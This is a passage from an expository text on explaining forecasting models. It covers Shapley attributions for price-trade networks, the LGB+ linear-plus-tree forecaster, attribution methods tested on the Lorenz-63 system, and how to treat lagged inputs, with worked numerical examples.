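Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, apply Shapley values to a linear VAR and a nonlinear neural network, both trained on June 2024 trades in ten NASDAQ stocks. Each model predicts the next price return and the next signed volume, which is positive when a buyer initiates the trade and negative when a seller does. The inputs are the previous 20 values of both series.

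For the VAR, each lag's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Computing exact Shapley values for the network would require evaluating about a trillion subsets of the 40 inputs, so Naviglio and Lillo approximate them with DeepExplainer, a program in the SHAP library that uses rules like DeepLIFT's.

The network's largest scores belong to the most recent trade, and they depart from the linear pattern in two ways:

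- The score for the last signed volume has the same sign as that volume but levels off for large trades. In the VAR, it would keep growing in proportion.
- The score for the last return depends on the direction of the last trade. If the price did not move, the return's score has the sign of the trade. If the price did move, the score usually has the opposite sign.

An input at its background mean always scores zero in a VAR, but in a network its score can be positive or negative. Suppose a network forecasts +1 after a purchase that leaves the price unchanged and −1 after a purchase that moves it, with the signs reversed for sales. If all four cases are equally common, the average forecast is 0, and it stays 0 if we know only the return or only the trade's direction. After a purchase with a return of zero, the forecast is +1, and the return and the direction each score ½. After a sale with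 a return of zero, the forecast is −1 and each scores −½, so the return's score changes sign even though the return is the same.

Naviglio and Lillo looked for such interactions by plotting one input's scores against another input's values. For a VAR, this plot is flat apart from the effects of correlation between the inputs. They also averaged the actual outcomes in the same way as the network's predictions and found broadly similar patterns, though the network exaggerated some asymmetries for large-tick stocks. The best buying and selling prices of these stocks usually differ by one tick, the smallest permitted price step.

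They then wrote the main patterns into a formula that uses only the last return r and the last signed volume v:

next return = α + A·tanh(βv) + sign(v)·[C − D·tanh(λ|r|)]

Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so the first tanh term limits the effect of large trades. The bracket is positive when the last price change was small and negative when it was large. The formula for the next volume has the same form but its own parameters. The table shows the share of variation that each model explained in the second half of the data, averaged here over the five stocks in each group.

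| Forecast | VAR, 20 lags | Neural network, 20 lags | Formula, 1 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns, large-tick stocks | 6.1% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Returns, small-tick stocks | 4.0% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Volume, large-tick stocks | 2.7% | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Volume, small-tick stocks | 9.7% | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The formula has six parameters per forecast and beats the network on average in every row, although the network does better for some individual stocks. This is good evidence that the patterns are real, but weaker evidence that the individual scores are accurate, since similar patterns appear in plain averages of the data.

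*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) builds a linear part into the forecaster from the start, using decision trees instead of a neural network. At each training step, the algorithm fits a small tree and a one-variable linear regression to the remaining errors and keeps whichever predicts better on observations left out of that step. Every forecast is therefore exactly the sum of a linear part and a tree part. The linear part is a sum of one term per variable, so only the tree part needs an attribution method.

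The exact division does not extend to variable importance, which Goulet Coulombe measures as the increase in squared error when a variable's values are shuffled. Suppose the forecast is perfect and shuffling moves the linear and tree parts by 1 each in the same direction. Shuffling the variable in either part alone raises the squared error by 1, while shuffling it in both raises the squared error by 4. The separate increases add up to only 2. The remaining 2 cannot be assigned to either part alone, so Goulet Coulombe reports it as a separate term.

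From 2007 to 2019, LGB+ forecast US unemployment one quarter ahead with a typical error 33% lower than a simple autoregression's. Recent unemployment and new benefit claims contributed much of this improvement through the linear part. But from 2022 to early 2025, the error of LGB+ was 39% higher than the autoregression's. The division between the two parts was exact in both periods.

### A nonlinear system with known equations

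For market or sales data, nobody knows the true function that the network is trying to learn. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in weather research:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A ReLU network trained to predict all three variables 0.25 time units ahead explained 99.99% of the variation in test data. The derivatives of the true forecast were also calculated from the equations and put into the formulas for gradient saliency, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This gave three reference attributions that did not depend on the network.

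Higgs and colleagues compared seven methods with these references at 500 points. The methods formed three families:

- gradient saliency
- gradient times input and three versions of LRP
- integrated gradients and exact Shapley values

The sizes of each method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for its own family, except for an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. Correlations with the reference for another family were 0.19 to 0.33. A derivative and a contribution relative to a baseline are different quantities, so the low correlations between families do not mean that some methods failed.

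The network's attributions agreed least with the references in the stable parts of the system, where its forecasts were most accurate. This is possible because accurate outputs do not guarantee accurate derivatives. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a forecast changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. Gradient saliency computes the network's own derivatives exactly, so if these differ from the true derivatives, the error is in what the network learned, not in the attribution method.

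Part of the pattern may arise because Higgs and colleagues measured agreement by the angle between the two sets of scores. An error of a given size changes this angle less where the true derivatives are large. The network's derivatives could therefore seem more accurate in the unstable regions even if their errors were the same size everywhere.

### Inputs that are lags of one series

Many forecasting networks take a long run of past values, such as the 90 days of sales in Kechyn's model. Neighbouring values tend to be similar, so replacing only one of them can create a history that would almost never occur. If the last three values are 100, 101 and 102, and the baseline is the long-run average of 80, replacing the middle value gives 100, 80, 102, a crash followed by a full recovery. A linear model's forecast changes by 21 times the middle value's weight, whatever the other values are, but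 a network's forecast from such an unfamiliar input may be arbitrary.

With a fixed baseline, Shapley values average over many such histories. Integrated gradients moves all the lags together, so the halfway point is still a smooth series (90, 90.5, 91). But a smooth input can still be unrealistic. Higgs and colleagues point out that even a line between two realistic states can pass through physically meaningless ones. They say researchers have not yet measured how much such inputs distort attributions in realistic Earth system models.

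They suggest changing physically related inputs together. For lags, this could mean treating a series' whole history as one input, much as Hopp's software withholds all the new figures for a variable at once. An Owen value could then divide the group's total among the individual lags, but this would bring back the broken histories.

Grouping also helps with linear models, where the scores of single lags can be hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster adds half of the latest change to the latest value. The last two values are 102 and 104, so the forecast is 105. If both baseline values are 100, the baseline forecast is 100. The latest value scores 6 and the earlier one scores −1, because a higher earlier value would have meant slower growth. If the inputs are instead the latest value and the latest change, their scores are 4 and 1. The total for the series is 5 either way.

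Comparing forecasts made on two dates is also difficult because each observation moves to a later lag when a new one arrives. In the linear forecaster L = 0.6a + 0.3b, a is the latest observation and b is the one before it. If the series runs 1, 3, 2, the forecasts made after the second and third observations are both 2.1, although they are for different periods. Comparing the inputs by position attributes −0.6 to a, which fell from 3 to 2, and +0.6 to b, which rose from 1 to 3.

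Comparing them by date gives different scores. The new observation of 2 adds 1.2, the observation of 3 contributes 0.9 less because its weight halves, and dropping the observation of 1 subtracts 0.3. Both sets of scores sum to zero, but only the comparison by date identifies the contribution of the new observation.
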